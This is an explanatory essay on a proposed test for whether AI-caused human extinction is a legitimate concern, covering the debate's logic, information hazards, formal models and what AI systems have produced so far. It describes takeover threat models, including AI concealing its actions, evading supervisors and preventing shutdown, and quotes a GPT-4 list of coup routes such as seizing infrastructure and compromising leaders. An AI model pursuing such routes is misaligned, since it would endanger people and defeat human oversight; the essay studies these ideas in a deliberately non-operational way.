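# The "novel plan nobody can refute" test for whether AI-caused human extinction is a legitimate concern

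## What the test says and what it is meant to settle

The "novel plan nobody can refute" test is a thought experiment about whether human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a legitimate concern. It holds that the concern would be legitimate if an AI came up with a new plan for killing every human being and nobody could say why the plan would fail. A reader might also be tempted to reason in reverse that, because no AI has produced such a plan, the concern is not legitimate. The test has no settled wording or known author, but it comes from a long-running argument that reached a mass audience in September 2026.

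Several terms in that argument have fairly exact meanings. Extinction means the death of every human being. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count, because some 800 million people would survive it. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. It might harm people without malice, because they stand in the way of those aims.

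### How the argument gets stuck

A post on the forum LessWrong, *We will be around in 30 years*, and its comments contain most of the dispute in brief. The poster expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) to arrive soon and be extremely powerful, thought it might kill large numbers of people, and considered safety work very important. But the poster thought people were overestimating how likely an AGI was to come up with a feasible way of killing everyone. In the poster's view, some of the proposed scenarios involved microscopic machines or biotechnology, with no believable account of how they would happen. Others amounted to saying that an AGI can think of plans we can't, and that this is enough. The poster granted that this was technically true, but called it "a cheap argument that can be used for almost anything".

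One commenter objected to where the test put the burden of proof. The poster, the commenter said, seemed to treat the task as impossible until somebody described concretely how to do it, which is a poor way to predict what a capable planner will manage. The commenter asked whether the poster had spent five minutes imagining how to take control of the future as an AGI. The poster had, and the plans mostly ended with humans disconnecting the AGI. The poster then asked whether the commenter had spent five minutes on reasons why an AGI might fail. The commenter said yes, and that "every reason I come up with involves the AGI being stupider than me."

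Neither exercise could have persuaded the other side. If a human imagines being an AGI and finds only flawed plans, that is what we'd expect whether or not a better planner could fix the flaws. And a commenter who thinks every obstacle would stop only a stupid AGI has already assumed that enough intelligence gets round any obstacle, which is the point in dispute. Further down the thread, the poster says they can conceive of many reasons why a plan of this sort would fail, and someone replies by asking for the main ones so that people can examine them. The test combines the sceptic's demand for a plan with the demand for a refutation from the people who worry.

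The same argument spread much more widely on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon, who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". That night Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making an AI's aims match what its makers intend), publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote. He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

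Critics objected that the warnings don't explain how AI would cause human extinction. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) asked, "How might that happen, exactly?" and found little detail and no evidence in Coxon's warning. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) granted for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent, and that nobody manages to unplug them. Marcus argued that someone must still explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to the annihilation of the whole species, and had never seen a sophisticated explanation.

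When people do try to answer, they often answer a different question. In the comments on *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* (Newport, 2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, one reader complained that news stories never describe how AI is going to kill us all, and remarked that even a nuclear launch would not wipe out all of humanity. Another reader offered a collapse of power, water and communications, after which most people would starve within months. That would be a catastrophe, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which was about extinction.

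Others have made more serious attempts. A team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, set aside its scepticism and tried to work out in detail how AI could cause extinction, as one of its members recounted in Scientific American. But a concrete scenario is hard to publish, for reasons of both persuasion and safety, and having one does not end the argument. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long sceptical essay from late November, opens by quoting such a scenario from the forecast *AI 2027*, under the heading "Really? Really?"

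The test is appealing partly because it would give everyone the same written plan to examine and criticize. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the people who predict disaster offer no standard argument or single text for critics to respond to.

### The test in steps

1. An AI produces a plan for killing every human being.
2. The plan is novel: the AI has not simply copied it from something people had already written.
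3. Nobody can refute it, which is to say that nobody can give a specific, correct reason why it would fail.
4. Therefore extinction by AI is a legitimate concern.

The first three steps describe events that witnesses could observe. The last is a judgement, and it doesn't follow from the others without a further premise connecting plans to concern. Two premises could make that connection, and they produce quite different tests.

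On the sufficient reading, the concern is legitimate if an AI produces such a plan, but if no AI does, nothing follows about whether the concern is legitimate. On the necessary reading, the concern is legitimate only if an AI has produced such a plan, so until then people can reasonably set it aside. With P for "an AI passes" and L for "the concern is legitimate", the sufficient reading is P → L, and the necessary reading is L → P, or equivalently not-P → not-L. Neither reading implies the other, so someone can accept one and reject the other.

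The two readings also have different counterexamples, so an objection can refute one without refuting the other. The sufficient reading fails if a plan can pass the test when the concern is unfounded, perhaps because the critics were the wrong people or because nobody could follow the plan well enough to judge it. The necessary reading fails if the concern can be well founded when nobody has a plan to show.

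The two camps favor different readings of the test. The LessWrong poster relies on something like the necessary reading, with a human or an AI as the planner, and doubts the risk because nobody has given a believable account of how extinction would happen. Somebody on Hubinger's side would presumably accept the sufficient reading and reject the necessary one. The two could therefore agree on the test and still disagree about what it showed if an AI failed it.

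The necessary reading also makes the legitimacy of a concern about future systems depend on present ones, the only systems anyone can test. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger described the risk from current AI as low. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. If the people who worry and the people who don't both expect today's models to fail, a failure today does little to decide between them. And if a new model passed next month, the concern would go from illegitimate to potentially legitimate overnight under this reading, although the danger would have been building for years.

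### Four claims that people run together

Before an AI's plan could kill anyone, several different things would have to be true:

- A workable plan exists. Some sequence of actions, possible in the real world, ends with every human dead.
- An AI can find it.
- An AI can carry it out.
- An AI would try.

When people talk past each other, much of the time it is because one side attacks one of these and the other side answers on another. Newport denies that the leading companies can build superintelligent machines, saying that we have "no idea how to create such machines" and that enlarging today's language models won't get there. This is a doubt about what an AI could find or do, and it leaves open whether a workable plan exists. The blogger Scott Alexander takes the other side in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), arguing that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more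 intelligent than the last and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human level. If Alexander is right, an AI is more likely to be able to find a workable plan if one exists, but his argument doesn't show that one does.

Carrying a plan out takes more than intelligence. One participant in the *We will be around in 30 years* thread thought that powerful nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) was probably possible, but that no designer could get it right on the first try. It would take rounds of physical experiments, many of them failures, and another participant pointed out that an AGI would have to run them without anyone noticing. Finding a plan is therefore not fully separate from executing it. An AI that needs experiments to finish its plan has to act in the world before it has a plan that works, which gives people a chance to catch it.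 An essay in Noema similarly suggests that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes through checkpoints that people could watch for.

According to Axios, before an AI became this dangerous, it would have to get much better at planning far ahead on its own, concealing what it was doing, evading the people supervising it, breaking into systems outside the lab and preventing anyone from switching it off. Only the first of these abilities has much to do with writing a plan, while the others are needed to carry one out.

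Motive is another separate question. The LessWrong poster accepted the two ideas usually raised about it. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so a very clever AI need not be kind. Instrumental convergence holds that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation, and might come into conflict with people over them. The poster still didn't expect extinction, because of doubts about something else. Axios distinguishes humans losing control of a powerful AI from humans using one as a weapon, and in the second case the AI needs no motive of its own because a person supplies the intention.

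The test bears mainly on whether a workable plan exists and whether an AI can find it. If good critics looked for flaws in a plan and found none, that would be some evidence for both. We might also learn a little about execution, since a plan that needs only an internet connection and some money is more worrying than one that needs a secret factory. We would learn almost nothing about motive, because an AI that writes down such a plan at a researcher's request has shown only that it follows instructions.

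### Legitimate and probable

Hubinger's estimate shows why "legitimate concern" and "probable outcome" should be kept separate. At its lowest, the estimate leaves almost a 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone in the coming decade. Someone can consistently believe that AI probably won't cause human extinction and that the risk deserves urgent attention. Axios notes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the reporter Amrith Ramkumar similarly described the researchers as saying that the worst case was "on the table", not necessarily that it was highly probable.

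Estimates of AI risk don't all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may or may not mean that everyone dies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording includes existential catastrophes that billions of people survive. The test concerns only extinction, so not all of these figures apply to it.

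The people who offer such numbers don't always put much weight on them either. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". But Hinton has also described estimates of this kind as wild guesses and gut feeling. That is Gold's whole objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Gold argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, so a percentage from a senior researcher suggests expertise and evidence that don't exist. But Gold also thinks it reasonable to warn the public about serious risks from AI and to explain how things could go wrong. On that view, a warning can be legitimate without a probability if it comes with an explanation.

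How large a chance makes a concern legitimate is a separate question that depends on what is at stake. A plan that critics failed to refute would explain how things could go wrong, in a form that other people could check, but it would not give a probability.

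## Why a convincing extinction scenario is hard to give

People who worry about extinction by AI are often vague about how it would happen, and critics tend to conclude that the worriers have no scenario to describe. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing, offered another explanation in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He described three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about this risk. He thought they would do so whether the worry was well founded or "total baloney", and that they also hampered people arguing against the risk.

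### A better argument can be a more dangerous one

The most direct way to show that something could end humanity is to describe how, step by step. The first paradox is that making each step more concrete strengthens the argument but also makes the outcome easier to bring about. Nielsen's example is an antimatter bomb. Working instructions that let almost anyone build one cheaply would make a far stronger case than speculation that an AI might one day find such instructions, but they would themselves be a disaster. Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that the "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad. He understood the frustration, but thought the vagueness was "something to celebrate and preserve".

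He later applied this to his own work. When he published a talk as *Which Future?* (2026), he cut a section on particular viruses, although everything in it was already public. He noted that critics can call a discussion of risk too vague if it omits such details and irresponsible if it includes them, and he thought omitting them was the better choice.

The paradox doesn't cover every extinction scenario. A precise account of how an asteroid impact would kill everyone doesn't help anyone cause one. The danger arises when a reader could act on the description, and it is greatest when acting takes few resources. A scenario that needs a vast industrial base is of little use to a lone reader, so people could probably describe it in more detail, although a later AI might read it too.

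A warning can be persuasive without including instructions for causing the harm. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them, and that they could spread unchecked and wipe out many species. As Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk* (2025), many of the researchers working towards mirror life explained the danger in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. To give a warning like theirs, scientists have to explain why our defences would fail, which is different from explaining how to make the organism.

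Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take a similar approach to AI. Their "deliberately non-operational" analysis sets out a chain from a hazardous process involving AI, through its spread and the failure of attempts to stop it, to a catastrophe from which people cannot recover. They insist that each link needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the rest. This gives critics something definite to attack. But they leave out what goes into the links, which is what a critic who asks exactly how it would happen wants to know.

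Leaving out the details isn't entirely safe. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a nuclear weapon was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee published the remark, and Nielsen reports that it prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs.

### A warning that works can look like a false alarm

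Nielsen's second paradox is that a strong enough argument for an existential risk will probably change what people do, and so avert the risk. If someone had published a convincing argument around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Nielsen also points to climate change. When he wrote, renewable energy use had recently been growing by about 15% a year and fossil fuel use by a few percent at most, partly because of fears about the climate.

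This is a weaker obstacle than the first, because an argument that persuades people to stop has served its purpose. The paradox only makes the prediction hard to check afterwards. Nielsen grew up worrying about both the ozone hole and acid rain. An international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, largely dealt with the ozone hole, while acid rain faded as a concern for reasons he only partly understands. Someone who later counted disasters would find none in either case, and couldn't tell from that whether a warning had worked or had been exaggerated.

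Putting the warning in conditional form avoids most of the problem, because "If anyone builds this, it will kill us" doesn't become false if nobody builds it. Alarming arguments also don't reliably change behaviour. Hubinger, for example, gave his warning while leading a team at a company that builds AI.

### Plans that people can describe

The third paradox is that any pathway humans can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. So a sceptic can always object that a scenario doesn't show what a superintelligence would add. Nielsen compares this to the trouble novelists have writing characters much cleverer than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the barrier "an opaque wall across the future".

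Nielsen himself says that we can know some of an AI's limits in advance. No AI will prove that 2+2=5 or break the laws of physics, and it probably won't solve the halting problem (deciding, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever finish). These limits don't obviously prevent an AI from killing everyone. The need for experiments is a more useful limit. Nielsen argues that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human bodies run on DNA, because that depends on accidents of history and has to be learned by observation.

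It is hard to say how much observation a superintelligence would need, though. Nielsen once claimed that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone, and would have needed many experiments before they even seemed possible. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was enough to suggest that enormous explosions were possible, since nobody then could explain what powered it.

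The paradox also depends on the assumption that describing a plan, finding it and carrying it out are the same ability. A person can describe beating a thousand chess grandmasters at once, at one second per move, without being able to do it.

People can also understand solutions they would never have found. A commenter in the *We will be around in 30 years* thread pointed out that in much of mathematics and engineering, the answer may be short and easy to check, even though finding it means searching through impossibly many candidates. The paradox therefore applies most strongly to plans that humans have to find for themselves and could also carry out.

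### Letting the AI write the plan

The test is meant to avoid the third paradox by having the AI find the plan, so that humans only need to check it. If the AI found a plan that people could understand but hadn't been able to find themselves, they would learn something they couldn't learn from any scenario written by humans.

But this leads back to the first paradox. Critics need a plan's details to attack it properly, and nobody can credibly call it irrefutable until many critics have had them. A plan that passes the test is also novel, so it isn't already in circulation, and capable people have tried and failed to find a fatal flaw in it. The more convincingly an AI passes, the stronger the reason not to let anyone read the plan. Even a plan that fails could be dangerous, because someone could use the refutation to repair it.

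In the same LessWrong thread, for example, one participant posted a scenario and then removed it. Another was annoyed, and thought it "VANISHINGLY unlikely" that posting the scenario made it more likely to happen. The objector made an exception for secret or insider information, but said that even then it would be better to delete the comment silently than to announce that there was something to investigate. A third comment mentioned a forum policy against brainstorming ways to end the world, on the grounds that such ideas are an information hazard (true information whose spread can cause harm). Its writer offered to continue in private.

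The objector may well have been right about that scenario, because an idea someone thinks up for a forum comment is unlikely to be new to anyone capable of acting on it. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a new plan that has survived expert criticism.

Removing a plan also makes it impossible to settle an argument about it. When one participant mentioned having deleted "a really good plan", someone replied that it wasn't good and that five minutes of actively looking for flaws would turn some up. Later readers couldn't tell who was right.

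### Would closed review help?

Showing the plan only to a small group of trusted experts and publishing their verdict would remove most of the danger of publication, but the experts could still be wrong. In 1946, Nielsen notes, physicists seriously investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Eight years later, the designers of the American thermonuclear bomb Castle Bravo expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would be inert. These were outstanding scientists working on their own subject. Reviewers of a novel plan would have less knowledge to draw on, and one false assumption could lead them to misjudge whether the plan would work.

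The public would also be less likely to believe a closed review. If a panel said it had seen a plan, couldn't fault it and wouldn't show it to anyone, people would have to trust the panel when they most wanted to check for themselves. Anyone who suspects AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products would suspect the panel too, especially if the companies had chosen its members. If the panel said the plan would fail but withheld its reasons, people who worry about extinction would also object that they couldn't check. And a closed panel of twelve couldn't establish that nobody can refute the plan, as the test requires, because only its members would have tried.

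If a prominent sceptic such as Marcus or Pinker read a plan in closed review and came out alarmed, that would probably persuade more doubters than the same verdict from a panel of safety researchers. But even a bare verdict would give away information, as Taylor's remark did, because people would learn that a workable plan probably exists and that an AI can find it. Closed review could help a government decide what to allow, but it probably wouldn't end the public argument.

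### Studying the risk without a scenario

Another way to avoid publishing a dangerous plan is to study the risk in a general mathematical model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what such a model would need to contain. They turned to theory because nobody should test whether AI causes extinction unless they are already confident that it doesn't, and even gathering indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI.

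The paper studies a hypothesis called "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. This is a drastic version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It also assumes an AI that can optimise without limit, and leaves open whether anyone could build one.

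Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice aims it straight at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can leave out much of the physics and still be useful for evaluating Bob's argument, but it must include the Moon's motion. Kovarik and colleagues take a common argument for extinction risk and work out in the same way what a model must include to evaluate each step.

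| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic building blocks | An agent with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings for resources | The agent can alter or dismantle virtually anything | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
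| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a region of space without people |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | At least one way round them: other agents that react flexibly, self-copying, restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or dynamics unknown to the designer | A model of Earth inside the game Minecraft |

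Two further conditions don't depend on the argument. First, the model's designers must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Chess, for example, is a poor model of a war between medieval kingdoms. Second, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find near-optimal strategies for the AI's goals and prove that they are near-optimal. If they can't, the model could still be useful for experiments, but it wouldn't support rigorous theoretical conclusions.

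It is hard to meet the last condition together with all the others. Experts can solve some versions of poker, but poker doesn't include humans who could be killed or a physical world that could be taken apart. The real world includes everything the argument needs, but nobody can solve it. Each condition seems to make a model more complex, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any informative model would be too complex to analyse rigorously. If so, current scientific methods can't be used to determine whether extinction by AI is a real danger.

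They have reasons to suspect this, but they don't prove that a manageable model is impossible. They also suggest that researchers might split the question into smaller problems and study each with a simpler model. The problems experts can solve also change over time. Nielsen compares the debate over AI with early climate science, in which the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks AI risk is still at the toy-model stage, and that it may be harder to model than the climate because a superintelligence could do something decisive that nobody can predict.

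An AI's plan wouldn't settle whether Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is true either, because the plan would describe only one route to extinction and the hypothesis is about almost every goal an AI might have.

### Whether an untestable claim deserves belief

A sceptic could reasonably find these paradoxes too convenient. Someone can appeal to the first if they have no scenario, the second if the disaster never comes, and the third if their scenario looks too ordinary. The poster in the LessWrong thread similarly called the assumption of an almighty AGI unfalsifiable.

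*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a more sweeping version of the argument from venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation rather than science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. On this reconstruction, the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and untestable, so it isn't a legitimate scientific concern.

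The usual reply is that an untestable claim can still be true. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will have carried other galaxies out of sight. Astronomers then couldn't check whether those galaxies existed, but the galaxies would still be there. Symmetry's *falsifiability and physics* gives string theory as an example of a serious theory in today's physics that may be untestable, because it concerns lengths too small for any foreseeable experiment to reach. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton objects to using falsifiability as a quick way to sort good claims from bad, because evidence supports claims in ways too complicated for one simple rule.

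This reply stops a sceptic from treating untestability as disproof, but it gives nobody a reason to believe in the risk. How much a missing scenario matters depends on whether we'd expect to see one if the danger were real. We would expect one for asteroids, because nobody has much reason to keep the details secret. Nielsen argues that people have good reasons not to publish a detailed scenario for AI, so its absence "isn't especially compelling". The missing scenario therefore leaves the probability of extinction roughly where it was.

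Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, make a narrower and better objection. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. But they argue that a theory about how AI training works should also make predictions about earlier systems, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable".

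Nielsen's paradoxes are no reason to exempt a theory from that demand. Researchers don't need to describe a way to kill anyone to check whether today's training methods produce unintended aims. Barnett and colleagues do some of this checking. They say that the book's theory would most naturally predict that people would catch current AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. This treats the behaviour of current AIs as evidence against the theory, which is hard to reconcile with their charge that it can't be tested. They explain the charge by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares keep claiming, after the fact, that their theory was compatible with whatever happened. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares could fix the problem by committing to predictions about the next models before those models come out.

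## What counts as a novel plan, and what AI systems have produced so far

To pass the test, a plan must be novel, because a familiar one might not show whether the AI can devise plans itself. Language models learn from a good deal of what people have written about the end of the world over the centuries, so a model could repeat a scenario that a human author devised for a thriller or a think-tank report.

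Familiar dangers may also have defences. Astronomers track large asteroids and health agencies watch for unusual outbreaks because people thought of those dangers in advance. Nobody can prepare in the same way for a plan that nobody has thought of, and such a plan might get round defences built for one particular danger. More general defences, such as a food reserve, would still help against many plans, including new ones.

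### Four grades of novelty

| Grade | What it means | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| New to the person asking | Experts already know it | A student hears for the first time how vaccines work |
| New to the experts | No specialist had thought of it or come across it | A botanist finds an undescribed plant in an old collection |
| New combination of known parts | Every part is familiar, but nobody had put them together | Fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome |
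| New principle | It depends on something science didn't know | Nuclear fission in 1938 |

The fish oil example comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist. In 1986 he noticed that one body of medical research reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil without doing any experiments, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

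The test needs a plan that is at least new to the experts. If it is new only to the person asking, a specialist can say where it came from. But newness to the experts is fairly weak evidence of ability by itself. Few serious researchers look for ways to kill everyone, so an AI might come up with something new just because nobody had looked.

A new combination of known components is better evidence, because specialists had access to the components and missed the connection. It is also the kind of novelty we might expect first from language models, which learn from far more fields than any one person can study. Critics can partly check such a combination by comparing each component with what they already know.

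A new principle would be more impressive, but it would make the test harder to run. Existing science wouldn't cover the plan, so critics couldn't judge it until somebody had done experiments. The test should therefore accept a new combination of known parts rather than require a new principle.

### A plan doesn't have to be new to work

An old plan would be as deadly as a new one if someone could carry it out. In a 2023 forum thread for beginners' questions about AI safety, one participant asked whether others could imagine a well-resourced and motivated group of humans causing extinction and, if so, why an AI couldn't execute the same plan. Another participant, a computational physicist, thought the need for experiments gave an AI good reason to avoid very new ideas and start from something that already exists.

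This objection seems right. Nobody has carried out the known plans. That could be because the plans would fail, or because nobody capable of carrying them out has wanted to try. A powerful AI could change who is able to carry out these plans without changing the plans themselves.

Information can be dangerous even if it is new only to the person asking. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, wrote in a late 2023 newsletter, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, that he had seen no evidence that AI would have a huge effect on the whole process of mounting a biological attack. But he suspected that if it ever did, it might be by exposing specialized procedures that some people already knew and the public didn't.

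Ng doubts a large effect because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tool speeds up a step that takes 10% of the effort, at least 90% of the effort remains, however fast the tool is. Planning is only one step in an attack, so better planning saves little if the rest of the work stays the same. But a new plan could replace the slow steps with easier ones. Novelty can therefore make a plan more dangerous, though a plan can be dangerous without it.

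The objection matters more if passing the test is necessary for the concern to be legitimate than if it is only sufficient. If passing is sufficient, requiring novelty only makes the test stricter. An AI with an old but workable plan would fail, but that wouldn't show the concern is illegitimate. If passing is necessary, people could set the concern aside even if an AI had a well-known plan and the means to carry it out, which would be absurd.

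### What people got when they asked

Ng's newsletter also describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4, which could call functions, or pieces of software that a user makes available to it. Ng gave it a pretend function for starting a global thermonuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are their biggest cause. Over numerous attempts with different wordings, GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Some of the press coverage got the experiment wrong. Thubron, for example, reported in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* that Ng asked ChatGPT "for ways to kill us all".

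Ng's experiment tested whether GPT-4 would use an obviously catastrophic option to reach a harmless goal. GPT-4 didn't have to plan anything, because Ng had given it the weapon. He concluded that the chance of a misaligned AI wiping us out by accident seemed "vanishingly small", but a test of one model with one conspicuous option is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Ng notes that companies had tuned models like GPT-4 with human feedback, which made them good at avoiding accidental harm, so the result shows that this training worked in an easy case.

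The 2023 forum thread contains a more direct attempt. One user wanted to show that concrete scenarios were easy to come by, and asked GPT-4 for mechanisms by which an AI could carry out a coup and gain power over humanity. GPT-4 began with a reminder that humans create and control AI systems. It then listed seven:

- taking over critical infrastructure
- manipulating public opinion
- gaining control of military systems
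- compromising political leaders
- disrupting economies
- mass surveillance
- building more advanced AI

Each came with a sentence or so of explanation. Readers of science fiction would recognize all of them, so at most they were new to the person asking. They are also about taking power, which an AI might do without killing everyone. They are too vague to refute, since "take over the power grid" only states an aim.

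The answers were no more original after more than three years of progress in AI. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, Cribb (2026) asked ChatGPT in October how it could make us extinct. It gave five routes: loss of control over a superintelligence, biological threats, autonomous warfare, failures of connected infrastructure, and a gradual loss of human control. ChatGPT answered more carefully than many humans do, distinguishing extinction from a collapse with survivors and noting that an infrastructure failure would have to be far worse and longer than an ordinary crisis to kill everyone. Cribb thought the answers agreed fairly well with the opinions of leading experts, and had the impression that an AI company might have written them.

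In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Chicago Sun-Times columnist Steinberg got much the same kind of answer from Google's Gemini. Within a couple of seconds, it listed four categories of risk and attributed them to "existential risk researchers and AI safety theorists", so the answer was openly second-hand. One category was the paperclip maximizer, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. According to the answer, an AI might "neutralize" humans who got in its way, which left Steinberg asking how.

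None of this is good evidence that AI systems can't find a new plan. Companies train public models to refuse detailed help with mass killing, so a model that could work out a plan would give the same vague answer as one that couldn't. The 2023 results are also out of date, because there are now far stronger models than GPT-4. All of these people asked a short question and got a short answer, whereas AI systems that have found something new have usually worked on the problem for much longer.

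### New results that experts could check

In July 2026 Anthropic announced a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical way to prove who sent a message) meant to withstand future quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, working largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, recovering a secret key now took about 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, roughly 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from a US standards competition.

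Birch calls this "genuinely new mathematics, found by a machine". Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a larger human role, in which one of the company's researchers developed the attack while "working with Mythos Preview". Either way, the experts who knew the scheme best hadn't found the weakness but could recognize it once they saw it.

Google DeepMind followed in November with two results on RSA, a widely used encryption method whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures that use 1024-bit keys, and to factor the keys themselves, with fewer resources than before. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. The attacks were new, but users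 could already defend against them by replacing 1024-bit keys, a legacy standard, with longer ones. A new plan can also fail if people have already strengthened whatever it attacks.

These discoveries show that AI can do more than repeat what people have written, but not that it can find a new way to kill everyone. Cryptographers can check an attack with mathematics and a computer, and software can check a formal proof. But a plan to cause human extinction would have to account for biology, machinery and the reactions of several billion people, and nobody could rehearse it.

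Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether a discovery has happened. In late November, rumours spread that an AI lab had broken 2048-bit RSA. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing the claim and that a panel of 21 cryptography experts was preparing a statement. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They didn't name the algorithm, and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, reported that as of 5 December no public evidence showed that anyone had broken 2048-bit RSA. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, but the public can't judge how new a finding is without knowing what it is, and the same would be true of an extinction plan reviewed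 in private.

### The enzyme system that two groups found

Biology offers a better example of how hard it is to certify novelty. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The company credited it to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing tool, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

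According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them. The system that attracted attention has a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it and a long run of evenly spaced repeats, but its function is unknown.

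Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist in Copenhagen, then said that his team had made the discovery first. The team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but hadn't published. Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the team had also shared its unpublished research with Claude.

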